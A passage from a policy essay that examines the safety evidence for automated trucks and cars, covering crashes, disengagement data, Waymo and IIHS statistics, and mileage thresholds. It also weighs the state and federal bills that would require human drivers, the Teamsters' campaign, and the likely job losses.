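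John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that the computer had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle. In Waymo's simulation, the computer avoided both by slowing and shifting slightly within its lane. That is believable, since a small change of speed is usually enough at 21 mph, and the computer could detect traffic behind the minivan while the driver was looking at the car. But Waymo received its driverless testing permit days after the crash, so the company had a strong reason to want the computer cleared.

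Safety drivers take over in a hurry and, like many of Gold's volunteers, often fail to check the lane they swerve into. One of Uber's test cars had a similar crash before Tempe, when its operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Hitting the parked car may well have been the better outcome, but nobody can tell from the crash report alone.

### The TuSimple truck

A truck crash on 6 April 2022 supports the Teamsters' demand more than any of the car crashes does. A truck from TuSimple, a developer of automated trucks, suddenly veered left on Interstate 10 in Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver and a test engineer were in the cab.

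According to the company's report to NHTSA, cited in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), the two had tried to switch on the automated driving system before its computer had finished starting up. The truck then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. At 65 mph a truck covers about 2.7 miles in that time, so the command could have been meant for road far behind it.

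The driver took hold of the wheel and steered back only after the truck had touched the barrier, according to KGUN 9's *TuSimple reports April crash to NHTSA* (2022). The barrier scuffed the left front tyre and damaged a radar unit, but nobody was hurt. The driver did not prevent the collision, but probably stopped it from becoming much worse. With the cab empty and the command still running, a truck at highway speed could have ground along the barrier or jackknifed across the lanes.

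But the people in the cab had also started the sequence, and TuSimple at first blamed human error. Carnegie Mellon University researchers interviewed for the Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) disagreed. They said that a driver should never be able to engage a system that isn't working properly, and that a truck should ignore commands even a few hundredths of a second old and be unable to turn that sharply at 65 mph. Team Overbot's racing robot and openpilot both had comparable precautions.

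TuSimple then changed the software so that nobody could engage the system unless the computer was fully working. The company later accepted that the computer and the driver shared responsibility, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*. The FMCSA closed its investigation in early 2023 without a penalty.

The override may also have been faulty. People familiar with TuSimple told the Wall Street Journal that safety drivers had complained that turning the wheel did not always shut off the system, and that managers had dismissed the complaints. The company's spokesman said it reviewed employees' concerns. If the complaints were right, a law that put a driver in each of these trucks would have protected people less than legislators supposed, because the state bills do not require a test of whether turning the wheel shuts off the system.

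In 2021, a driverless car run by the Chinese company Pony.ai crashed in California with nobody at the wheel to correct its course. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, a series of errors switched off the car's system, and it quickly hit barriers in the road. A driver with hands on the wheel might have prevented the crash, and so might a backup computer that kept the car in its lane. When the state's Department of Motor Vehicles restored the company's permit, it required a safety driver.

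### Disengagement reports

Crashes like these make the news, but the ones a driver prevents don't, so researchers and journalists looked for prevented crashes in California's disengagement reports. The state required companies that tested with safety drivers to report each year the miles they had driven and every disengagement that followed a technical failure or was needed for safety.

The public soon began ranking companies by miles per disengagement. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported about 18,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo about 13,000. But Baidu had driven only about 108,000 miles, with six disengagements. If disengagements happen randomly at a constant rate, six is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about two to 13 over that distance. Baidu's real figure could therefore have been anywhere from 8,000 to 49,000 miles, a range that includes Waymo's.

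Even with more miles, the disengagement count would not measure safety, because each company decided for itself when safety required a takeover. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets will also have fewer disengagements than one that tests in central San Francisco. A cautious driver who takes over whenever something looks odd makes the system look worse than a driver who watches television. The Tempe driver took over only once in the last 19 minutes of her trip, a fiftieth of a second before the impact.

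### Simulating the missing crash

Whether a driver prevented a crash depends on what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Waymo runs simulations after each disengagement to find out, according to Government Technology.

To simulate what would have happened without a takeover, engineers start with the car's recordings of the position and speed of everything its sensors detected up to that moment. They remove the driver's action and let the software keep driving in a computer model of the scene. If the simulated car touches something, the company counts a simulated contact and estimates its severity from the speeds and angles.

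In the 14 months to November 2015, Google's cars drove about 424,000 miles in California with 341 disengagements, according to the first counts it published. In 272 of them the car detected a fault and alerted the driver, and in the other 69 the driver took over for safety. When Google simulated those 69 without the takeover, 13 ended in contact with something, in two cases a traffic cone. In 2020, Waymo published a fuller count covering 6.1 million miles with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles. It reported 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones, and judged that none of the 47 had caused, or would have caused, severe injuries. Nearly all involved a mistake or traffic violation by another road user.

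By Waymo's own figures, drivers prevented 29 of the 47 contacts that would otherwise have happened. But the rate fell from about one prevented contact every 33,000 miles in the first report to one every 210,000 miles in 2019. Phoenix's wide suburban streets probably explain part of the fall, and better software probably explains the rest. At the 2019 rate, someone supervising 100,000 miles a year would prevent one contact, usually a minor one, about every two years. If Bainbridge is right, people who wait that long between such events will supervise poorly.

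These counts depend on assumptions that outsiders can't check. In the motorcycle crash, the minivan swerved away from a merging car. In the simulation the minivan stays in its lane, so an engineer has to decide how the merging driver would have responded. An optimistic assumption turns a collision into a near miss. The simulation may also include only the objects that the car's software detected, in which case a pedestrian it missed can't appear in a simulated crash.

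Waymo makes these choices about its own product, and nobody else can rerun the cases without its recordings. To its credit, the company has published some unflattering results, including the 13 contacts in 2015. It would be better for a regulator to choose a sample of takeovers, obtain the recordings and commission its own simulations.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Since 2020 Waymo has carried the public in cars with nobody in the driver's seat, so its crash record no longer depends on simulating the crashes a safety driver prevented. Waymo counts more than 270 million miles without a driver through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing an injury, and 95% fewer causing a serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

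The first percentage corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which means Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes, whoever was at fault, and human drivers would have been in about 1,026. A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck, but part of it could come from the benchmark, because Waymo has to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same kinds of streets, and the police never hear of many minor injuries.

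The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that companies must report scrapes that an ordinary motorist would not bother to mention. The institute's researchers therefore read federal reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles on public roads and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

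The institute's injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's, which is good evidence that Waymo has not exaggerated. It is also awkward for Jerry Wood, who had cited the institute's earlier work to argue against automated vehicles in Kansas. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the institute cautioned that the sample was small.

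Both studies compare Waymo with an average driver. Philip Koopman (2023), a Carnegie Mellon engineer and TuSimple critic, told Congress that the average of about one death per 100 million miles includes drunk and distracted people in old cars. A rested professional driver should do better, so beating the average doesn't show that a computer drives better than a good trucker.

The comparison also does not test the Teamsters' proposal, which would keep the computer and add a person. A direct test would run the same software on the same streets with and without a supervisor. Waymo's 2019 simulations suggest a supervisor would prevent some minor contacts, and its 2018 crashes suggest a supervisor would occasionally cause one. The net benefit on city streets is probably small. Some crashes would happen with or without a supervisor. In September 2025, for example, a motorcyclist ran into the back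 of a Waymo car and fell, and another car hit and killed him. A person in the Waymo's driver's seat could have done very little to prevent this.

Raw crash counts can make a safe fleet look dangerous. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November, as one would expect of the company that does most of the driving. In Los Angeles, Waymo's crashes tripled in 2025 as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per million miles fell, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

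San Francisco, which had 267 of the year's 572 crashes, provides a rough check. Waymo drove about 13.6 million miles in the Bay Area in the first quarter of 2026, based on the totals it published for the end of December and the end of March. At that pace, it would have driven about 48 million miles by mid-November, and the 267 crashes would come to between five and six per million miles. If 22% of them were worth reporting to the police, as in the institute's sample, the rate would be about 1.2 per million miles, close to the institute's 1.28.

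### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". On 5 November, three of them had driven into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it, Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

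Waymo had already tried to fix the problem by keeping its cars off freeways and issuing a recall after 13 incidents around construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It resumed freeway trips later in the year, and the November incidents followed. The ban lasts until Waymo can show that its cars respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo has also suspended freeway rides in other states.

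The company points out that the California incidents caused no injuries or collisions. None of the crash comparisons include them for the same reason, even though a car among road workers is plainly dangerous. Waymo's published 82% figure comes from a comparison with human drivers on surface streets, so it is not evidence about freeways, where automated trucks spend most of their time.

A driver in the seat would probably have prevented these incidents. Cones, signs and flashing lights are visible for several seconds, which gives an attentive person time to stay out of a closed lane. VaMP and Otto's trucks both relied on their safety drivers at construction zones. Waymo is responding similarly by continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

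This supports requiring a driver while the software has a known weakness, which is also how Waymo is using its specialists. It supports a permanent requirement less strongly, because the department's test for lifting the ban is based on how the car performs. Human drivers enter closed work zones too, and without freeway mileage for the computer and a comparable count for people, nobody can tell which does it more often. The department acted mainly because the incidents continued after the company said it had fixed the problem.

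### How many miles are enough

Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are rare. Suppose that a fleet drives N miles without a fatal crash and that its true rate is r fatal crashes per mile. If crashes happen independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rN). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so rN = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/N

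If a fleet has no fatal crashes, the 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate is about 3 divided by the miles it has driven, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a fleet is no worse than one fatal crash per 100 million miles therefore takes 300 million miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash raises the 3 to about 4.7 and two raise it to about 6.3, so the fleet would then need 470 or 630 million miles. Waymo's 270 million miles are too few to settle the question for deaths, though they are ample for injuries.

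The human rate is higher for trucks. In recent years, large trucks in the United States have been in roughly 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Matching that rate takes about 176 million miles without a fatal crash (3 ÷ 1.7 × 100 million). Most of those crashes happen off the interstates, which are safer per mile than other roads, so a fair benchmark for a truck that runs only on interstates would be lower and take more miles to match.

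The clearest mileage data so far come from the roughly 500,000 miles that Aurora's trucks drove under the beacon waiver, some of them with an observer aboard. The table shows how much a spotless record would establish over that distance and longer ones.

| Miles with no fatal crash | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Compared with human truck drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 600 | About 350 times as high |
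| 10 million | 30 | About 18 times as high |
| 40 million | 7.5 | About 4 times as high |
| 176 million | 1.7 | Equal |

Driving 500,000 miles without a death is consistent with trucks that are far safer than human drivers and with trucks that are hundreds of times more dangerous. The trucks' behavior in testing makes the second possibility implausible, but the record of deaths can't rule it out.

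TuSimple's safety claim after the Tucson crash had the same weakness. The company said it had been responsible for one incident on the road in 7.2 million miles of testing, compared with more than 500,000 crashes a year involving large trucks. American trucks drive roughly 330 billion miles a year, so an ordinary fleet would have had about 11 crashes over TuSimple's distance. But those 11 would include crashes that other drivers caused, which TuSimple left out of its own count. TuSimple had also done nearly all its driving with safety drivers who could take over, so its record could not show how its trucks would do without them.

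The test is also hard to pass. A truck as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of going 176 million miles without a fatal crash. A truck twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A regulator who required zero fatal crashes would therefore reject many trucks that are safer than human drivers, but allowing some fatal crashes would take several times the mileage.

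Injury crashes provide evidence sooner. Large trucks have roughly one every three million miles, so at the human rate a fleet could expect about 13 in 40 million miles, and a much lower count would be informative. But Quartz (2026) reports that analysts cite the rarity of catastrophic crashes as a limit on Waymo's data, and the problem is worse for trucks. A truck could avoid common rear-end collisions and still make a rare, fatal mistake at full speed. Each major software update also makes the earlier miles less relevant.

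Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. If each covers 200,000 miles a year, the fleet would need more than four years to reach 176 million miles. At that rate, the 30,000 trucks Aurora forecasts for 2030 would need about 11 days. If deployment goes to plan, most evidence about deaths will come only after many trucks are on the road, so any earlier decision to remove the driver has to rest on injury crashes, track tests and simulations.

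## Driver-seat bills: safety rule or job protection?

Legislators in California and Colorado passed four bills between 2023 and 2026 that would have required a human driver in heavy automated trucks, and their governors vetoed all four. Congress has passed no law on automated trucks, which suited the Teamsters for some years.

### The 2017 federal bills

In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which covered only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee's chairman, John Thune, wanted to include trucks, but Gary Peters of Michigan, a state with many union members, did not. The Teamsters lobbied hard, and in October the committee approved a bill that left out heavier trucks. The full Senate never voted on it, and neither bill became law.

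The union had kept Congress from overriding state rules on trucks, but this did not require any truck to have a driver. In 2018 FMCSA, the trucking regulator, decided that its existing safety rules did not require a human driver. Since then, the main legal barriers to driverless trucks have been state law and a few federal rules that assume somebody is aboard, such as the one on warning triangles. The office of Rep. Fong, a California Republican, says he wants Congress to write FMCSA's interpretation into law.

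### The UPS contract

Unions can also seek job protections directly from employers. In January 2018 the Teamsters asked UPS, the largest employer of their members, to promise not to deliver packages by drone or driverless vehicle. The contract that took effect later that year did not include that promise. It required UPS to tell a joint committee in advance about technology that would reduce the number of union jobs, and to give union members any new work the technology created that replaced union work. The 2023 contract, which runs until July 2028, takes the same approach.

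These terms are weaker than a driver-seat requirement. If a driverless truck replaced a UPS driver, the union could claim the job of monitoring it, but one person might monitor many trucks. UPS also had reason to keep driverless trucks as an option. It bought a stake in TuSimple in 2019, and TuSimple's trucks hauled UPS loads in Arizona with a safety driver and an engineer aboard.

A contract has the advantage that the union can bargain for jobs simply because its members want them, without having to show that the jobs make anyone safer. But a contract binds only the company that signs it, and a driverless fleet with no union members could undercut UPS on price. The union therefore has good reason to want a law that covers every company.

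### Four vetoes

In September 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 316, a California bill that would have required a safety driver in heavy automated trucks for at least five years. He wrote that existing regulation was sufficient and that the bill was "not needed at this time" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*, 2023). He promised that the Department of Motor Vehicles would write its own rules transparently (Carrier Management, 2023). He also told the state's labour agency to look for ways to soften the effect on employment, treating safety and jobs as separate problems. A year later he vetoed AB 2286 for much the same reasons.

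Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, objected more broadly to his state's 2025 bill. He argued that human error causes most crashes, so a rule that slowed the adoption of driverless trucks could lead to more deaths. The bill had passed by 55 to 9 in the House and 27 to 8 in the Senate, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. Those margins were large enough to override a veto, but Polis vetoed the bill on 29 May, after the legislature had adjourned for the year.

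That argument is incomplete. The bill would have left the computer driving and added a person to watch it, so it would not have brought back ordinary human error. It could have cost lives in only two ways, by causing bad takeovers or by making the trucks so expensive that companies kept using human drivers. The second is plausible, but it matters only if the computer is the safer driver. The Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* (2026) likewise stresses a federal figure that human error or misbehaviour is a critical factor in more than 90% of crashes. Like the statistics Jerry Wood criticised in Kansas, that figure does not include the crashes people avoid, and it cannot include the new ones a computer might cause.

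Polis also wrote that "no other state has such a mandate", according to Truck Driver News, but Kentucky had one at the time.

### Kentucky's two-year rule

In 2024 Kentucky's legislature passed HB 7, a bill to allow driverless vehicles on the state's roads. Governor Andy Beshear vetoed it because he wanted a long period of testing with a licensed person behind the wheel first. The House overrode the veto 61 to 31 and the Senate 21 to 15, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are topic of state legislative efforts*. The Teamsters had called the legislation dangerous.

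Yet the Kentucky law included a driver requirement, which the union had failed to get in California. It required a qualified human driver in any fully autonomous vehicle whose declared weight, including its trailer, was above 62,000 pounds. The driver had to monitor the vehicle and intervene if necessary, but the law did not specify which seat. The rule was to last until 31 July 2026.

A union can more easily win a concession like this in a bill that the industry wants. Kentucky's rule gave the union two years of drivers in the heaviest trucks, and gave developers an end date that applied whether or not anyone had measured the rule's effect. A 2025 bill proposed extending the rule to July 2031, and the 2026 session had another bill on the subject. Unless one of them passed, the requirement has now lapsed.

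### Other states and Colorado's second attempt

Jenkins (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that bills like California's failed in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas in 2025. Texas instead required companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles. Nevada's SB 395 also did not become law. In 2026 the Alaska House unanimously passed a driver requirement, but the Senate did not act on it. Narrower bills also failed, including one in Alabama on oversized loads and one in Iowa on hazardous materials.

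Supporters of Colorado's HB26-1286 tried to avoid Governor Polis's veto by putting the question on the ballot, because the governor can't veto a measure that legislators refer to voters. In March the Teamsters (2026) rallied at the capitol for what they called the first statewide vote on automated vehicles. On 11 May the bill still referred a measure to voters, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1286* (2026). Polis vetoed the bill on 28 May, so legislators had presumably removed the referral before the final vote.

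Polis's office had offered a compromise that would have required a person only in vehicles such as school buses, oversized trucks and trucks carrying hazardous materials. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that the bill's backers refused it. That was probably a mistake from the union's point of view, because they ended up with no requirement at all, and a House committee in Washington had just approved something very close to the compromise.

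Some campaigners have since asked for less than a required driver. In October 2026, advocates including Teamsters official Daniel Cook urged New Mexico's legislators to make companies obtain a permit that the state could revoke. Companies currently need only give the state five days' notice and obey its traffic laws, according to KANW's *Advocates urge New Mexico lawmakers to enact stricter regulations on automated commercial* (2026). Cook told legislators that an automated system in a truck he drove had read a speed limit sign and slammed on the brakes. A permit system would let officials act on such faults without first deciding whether every truck needs a driver.

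### California opens its roads

California was the last state to prohibit heavy driverless trucks. On 28 April 2026 its DMV finalised rules that ended the ban. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to carry freight commercially. It must drive 500,000 miles in each test phase and submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Aurora, Gatik and Kodiak had permits by August, and Kodiak's required a safety driver.

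The mileage requirement is a useful test of basic competence but a weak test of crash risk. A truck that averaged one injury crash per million miles, about three times the human rate, would have about a 60% chance of covering 500,000 miles without one. Most of the assurance must therefore come from the safety case and the DMV's power to revoke a permit.

Teamsters California had said that a change this large belonged in the legislature, according to Used Car News' *Union Group Slams Truck Regulations*. The union had already won there twice. On 5 August it sued in Alameda County Superior Court. The defendants include the DMV, other state agencies and their leaders, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026) in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*.

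The petition's main claim is procedural. California requires a detailed study, the Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment, for any regulation whose costs or benefits will reach $50 million in a year. According to NEFI, a fuel dealers' trade group, the DMV used a shorter process meant for smaller regulations. The union argues that the rules will lead companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians, and that the DMV left this spending out of its analysis, the Missoula Current reports. The union's lawyers therefore have to stress how much investment driverless trucks would bring to the state, which is normally the industry's argument.

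The Teamsters (2026) also contend that the DMV failed to consider the danger to other motorists. But the union is not asking the court to require a driver. If the union wins, the court could cancel the rules and restore the old ban, but the DMV could then do the study and adopt similar rules. A win would delay driverless trucks and force the state to publish an estimate of the jobs at stake. By then California will have a new governor, who may be more willing than Newsom to sign a driver bill.

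### The BUILD America 250 Act

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. The bill contains the first federal framework for automated trucks and buses that cross state lines. Manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that a vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

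Summaries of the bill differ on when a person must be aboard, but they are compatible. *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks is working its way through* (Cannon, 2026) lists two cases: vehicles carrying minors, such as school buses, and those carrying hazardous materials in quantities that require warning placards. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) adds that a Level 3 truck must have a person in the driver's seat who can take over. The first two cases apply at every level of automation the bill covers, and the third applies only to trucks that need a person anyway. A Level 4 truck with an ordinary load could run with no one aboard.

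The wording of the first two cases is looser than a driver-seat requirement. In *Amendment Offered by Mr. García of Illinois*, García (2026) proposed inserting "properly qualified and licensed to operate the vehicle" after "operator", which suggests that the committee's draft did not include this requirement. Under that draft, a school bus could perhaps have met the rule with an adult aboard who could not drive it.

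García also wanted a licensed operator on larger public buses and on coaches for ten years. After that, the requirement would have continued unless a federal bus-testing facility found that people were unnecessary for a list of tasks. These include taking control if the technology fails, but also helping frail passengers to board, handling fares, dealing with unruly riders and making "ethical judgments based on intuition, philosophy, and moral values". No testing facility could measure the last of these. The rest of the list is a sensible way to write such a rule, because it names the work a person does and ties the requirement to whether something else can do it.

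Federal pre-emption is the other point in dispute. Fong's office says the bill establishes a federal framework over state laws that require human drivers. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) reads the text much more narrowly, and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS BUILD America 250 Section by Section* supports Sidley. The bill would extend an existing power, in 49 U.S.C. 31141, to cover automated trucks. Under that power, FMCSA can set aside a state safety rule that is stricter than a federal one if the agency also finds any one of the following:

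- the state rule has no safety benefit
- it is incompatible with the federal rule
- it places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce

A state's driver requirement would therefore stand until FMCSA ruled against it, and a trucking company could not use the provision to ask a court to strike the requirement down. FMCSA has seldom used this power. An earlier bill in Congress, the *AMERICA DRIVES Act*, would have gone further by expressly displacing state laws that require a human occupant.

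Under the first of these grounds, FMCSA could find that a driver requirement had no safety benefit if the legislature defended it only as a way to save jobs. A state that wanted to keep its law would have to defend it as a safety measure, whatever its legislators' motives. Even a real safety benefit might not protect the law, since the agency could still object to the burden on commerce.

Both sides praised the bill. Kodiak's chief executive said it would replace a patchwork of state regulations with one federal standard. The Teamsters (2026) commended the committee for a framework that state and local governments could build on. On Sidley's reading, the union's description is more accurate for now, though a more active FMCSA could change that. The bill also met several of the union's smaller demands. Remote staff would have to work in the United States, people who take over or drive remotely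 would need commercial licences, and their time monitoring a truck would count towards the limits on working hours.

None of this is law. The full House never voted on the bill, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* predicts that Congress will extend the existing highway law instead. The next Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democratic majorities, may revive the text or start again. The framework's chances are better because Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to chair the House committee, was its senior minority member when it approved the bill.

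### The featherbedding charge

Featherbedding means making an employer pay for work that nobody needs. *Featherbedding in Trucking* (2026), on the blog A Plebe's Site, applies the word to keeping a person in a truck that can drive itself. The legal meaning is much narrower. Since 1947 federal labour law has barred unions from extracting pay for services that nobody performs, and in 1953 the Supreme Court held that the ban does not cover useless work that somebody actually does. A supervisor who watches the road is working, so a driver-seat requirement would be featherbedding only in the everyday sense.

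The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more careful case in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026). The union began with men who drove horses, then recruited motor-vehicle drivers and retrained its own members when motor vehicles arrived. R Street argues that the union now wants to stop the next change. In its California suit, the union objects to a missing study but asks for the whole regulation to be thrown out, while its public statements focus on 80,000-pound vehicles. R Street concludes that the safety language conceals a labour-protection argument, though it concedes that the procedural complaint may have merit.

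The Teamsters' move from wagons to motor trucks is a poor comparison, because a truck needed a driver as much as a wagon did. The Teamsters of 1910 could support the new machine and keep their jobs, which today's drivers can't do with self-driving trucks. Canceling a regulation is an ordinary court remedy when an agency skips a required study, and the agency would have to do that study before issuing a replacement.

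The Teamsters have also been open about wanting to protect jobs. The headline of a news release from their Nevada campaign put "Job Elimination" ahead of "Unsafe Roads", and the California petition describes driverless trucks as an existential threat to members' livelihoods. Supporters of the bills have argued all along that a law can serve two purposes, and they are right. Building codes, for example, protect both residents and electricians' wages, and people don't consider the wiring rules a fraud for that reason.

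Each part of a driver-seat bill has to be justified by the purpose it serves, whether safety or job protection. The bills' details are better evidence of that purpose than anyone's motives. Several state bills have end dates, which fit a safety purpose, but the union's federal framework has none. A bill that lets the operator ride in the sleeper berth protects a job far better than it prevents a crash. California's 10,001-pound threshold would also have covered UPS delivery vans, according to Insurance Journal's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Have Human Drivers Ride in Autonomous Trucks* (2023). The argument about a heavy truck's stopping distance applies much less to vans, but a great many union members drive them.

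### Firemen and train crews

American railroads and the firemen's union had a similar argument sixty years ago. A steam locomotive needed a fireman to tend the fire and boiler. Diesel locomotives had no fire or boiler, but a 1937 agreement kept firemen on most of the larger ones. The railroads called this featherbedding. The union replied that the fireman watched the track on the engineer's blind side and could stop the train if the engineer collapsed.

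A presidential commission concluded in 1962 that freight trains and yard engines could run safely without firemen. The union threatened a national strike, and in 1963 Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration. The arbitrators let the railroads eliminate up to 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Firemen with ten years' seniority could stay until they retired or left. Many of the others got offers of comparable work, and the newest got severance pay. The arbitrators protected most of the existing firemen but let the railroads phase out the job, whereas a permanent driver-seat requirement would also preserve the job for future workers.

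Arkansas had laws that required minimum train crews, and a federal court struck them down after finding that the extra crew members made no substantial difference to safety. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1968 because it found the evidence conflicting and largely inconclusive, and it left the choice to legislators.

A similar dispute arose when railroads wanted to cut crews from two people to one. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring two, though it admitted having no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were more dangerous. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 and declared state crew laws preempted. A federal appeals court set that decision aside in 2021. In 2024 the agency adopted a two-person rule with exceptions, relying heavily on studies of what conductors do, especially in emergencies.

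Individual accidents did not settle whether a second crew member makes trains safer. In 2013 an oil train that a lone engineer had parked for the night rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people, but Canadian investigators could not establish that a second person would have prevented it. The train that derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 had a crew of three, who could not prevent the derailment but afterwards uncoupled the locomotives and moved them away from the fire.

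In the railroad disputes, the fireman or conductor was a second person in a cab that already had an engineer. A truck has only one driver, so removing that driver is a bigger step than anything the railroads proposed and deserves better evidence. That evidence is also easier to get for trucks. Railroads seldom ran comparable trains with and without the extra person, but trucks with the same software now drive the same Texas highways, some with an observer in the seat and some with nobody in it. FMCSA could require companies to report crashes and near misses separately for the two groups.

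### What a driver costs

A driver's wages and benefits make up about 44% of the cost of running a truck, according to the blog. That matches the American Transportation Research Institute's 2024 figures, in which the driver accounts for about $1.00 of the $2.26 cost per mile. Jenkins cites a 2026 University of Illinois study that estimated savings of 35% from driverless trucks. The saving is smaller than the driver's share, presumably because sensors, computers and remote staff also cost money.

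With those figures, it is possible to estimate how dangerous an unsupervised truck would have to be for a driver to be worth the cost on safety grounds alone. At $1.00 a mile, supervising 100 million miles costs $100 million. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $14 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of a rule. The supervisors would therefore have to prevent about seven deaths per 100 million miles:

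$100 million ÷ $14 million ≈ 7

Human-driven trucks are in about 1.7 fatal crashes over that distance, with slightly more deaths than crashes. Even if supervisors caught every fatal error, the expense would be justified only if the unsupervised computer were about four times as deadly as a human driver. If they caught half, it would have to be about eight times as deadly. Counting injuries and damage would lower these multiples somewhat.

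This is a strong argument against a permanent requirement, since nobody should put a truck four times as deadly as a human-driven one on the road, but it is much weaker against a temporary one. In about a year, Aurora's planned 200 trucks could drive the roughly 40 million miles needed to rule out that they are four times as deadly, but only miles with the cab empty would count. A requirement that covered every truck would therefore prevent companies from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. Staged permits like California's avoid this problem by first letting a limited number of trucks run with nobody in the cab.

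The calculation is too harsh on the union because it counts the whole wage as a loss to society. If a driver would otherwise be unemployed, much of that dollar a mile moves from shippers and shoppers to the driver. But requiring a driver in the seat is an expensive way to help drivers. A company that saved $100,000 a year on a truck could pay generous severance and still be better off. The highway bill offers far less, authorising $27.5 million for training in its first year, or about $14 for each of the country's roughly two million heavy-truck drivers.

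### How many jobs

The figures for California differ mainly because they count different people.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | The head of the California Labor Federation in 2023, in Insurance Journal | Jobs the state would lose if companies removed drivers |
| More than 200,000 | The Teamsters' 2026 petition | Employed semi-truck drivers in the state |
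| A "similarly large number" | The same petition | Self-employed drivers of vehicles from 10,001 to 25,999 pounds |
| 400,000 or more | News coverage | The petition's two groups added together |

TopMark Funding's *Teamsters Sues California DMV Over Autonomous Trucking Rules* quotes the petition's claims that the trucks could "eventually wipe out" 200,000 long-haul jobs and that van and box-truck drivers "could also be impacted". Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* adds the two groups together, which treats a possible effect on van and box-truck drivers as if it were as likely as the loss of long-haul work. Even the 200,000 is roughly the number of heavy-truck drivers employed in the state, most of whom do not belong to the Teamsters. Losses would reach that number only if computers took over port runs and local deliveries as well as freeway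 driving.

National studies that consider the type of work find smaller shares. The sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated in 2018 that about 294,000 long-distance jobs were most at risk, and expected some new local driving jobs with lower pay. The economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco put the number at 300,000 to 400,000 in 2020. Both estimates are well under a quarter of the country's heavy-truck drivers. In 2022 Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav found that automation might take over about a tenth of long-haul driving hours if it worked only in the sunny southern states, and as much as 94% if it worked in all weather. Aurora's 2026 software for rain and fog makes the higher figure more relevant now.

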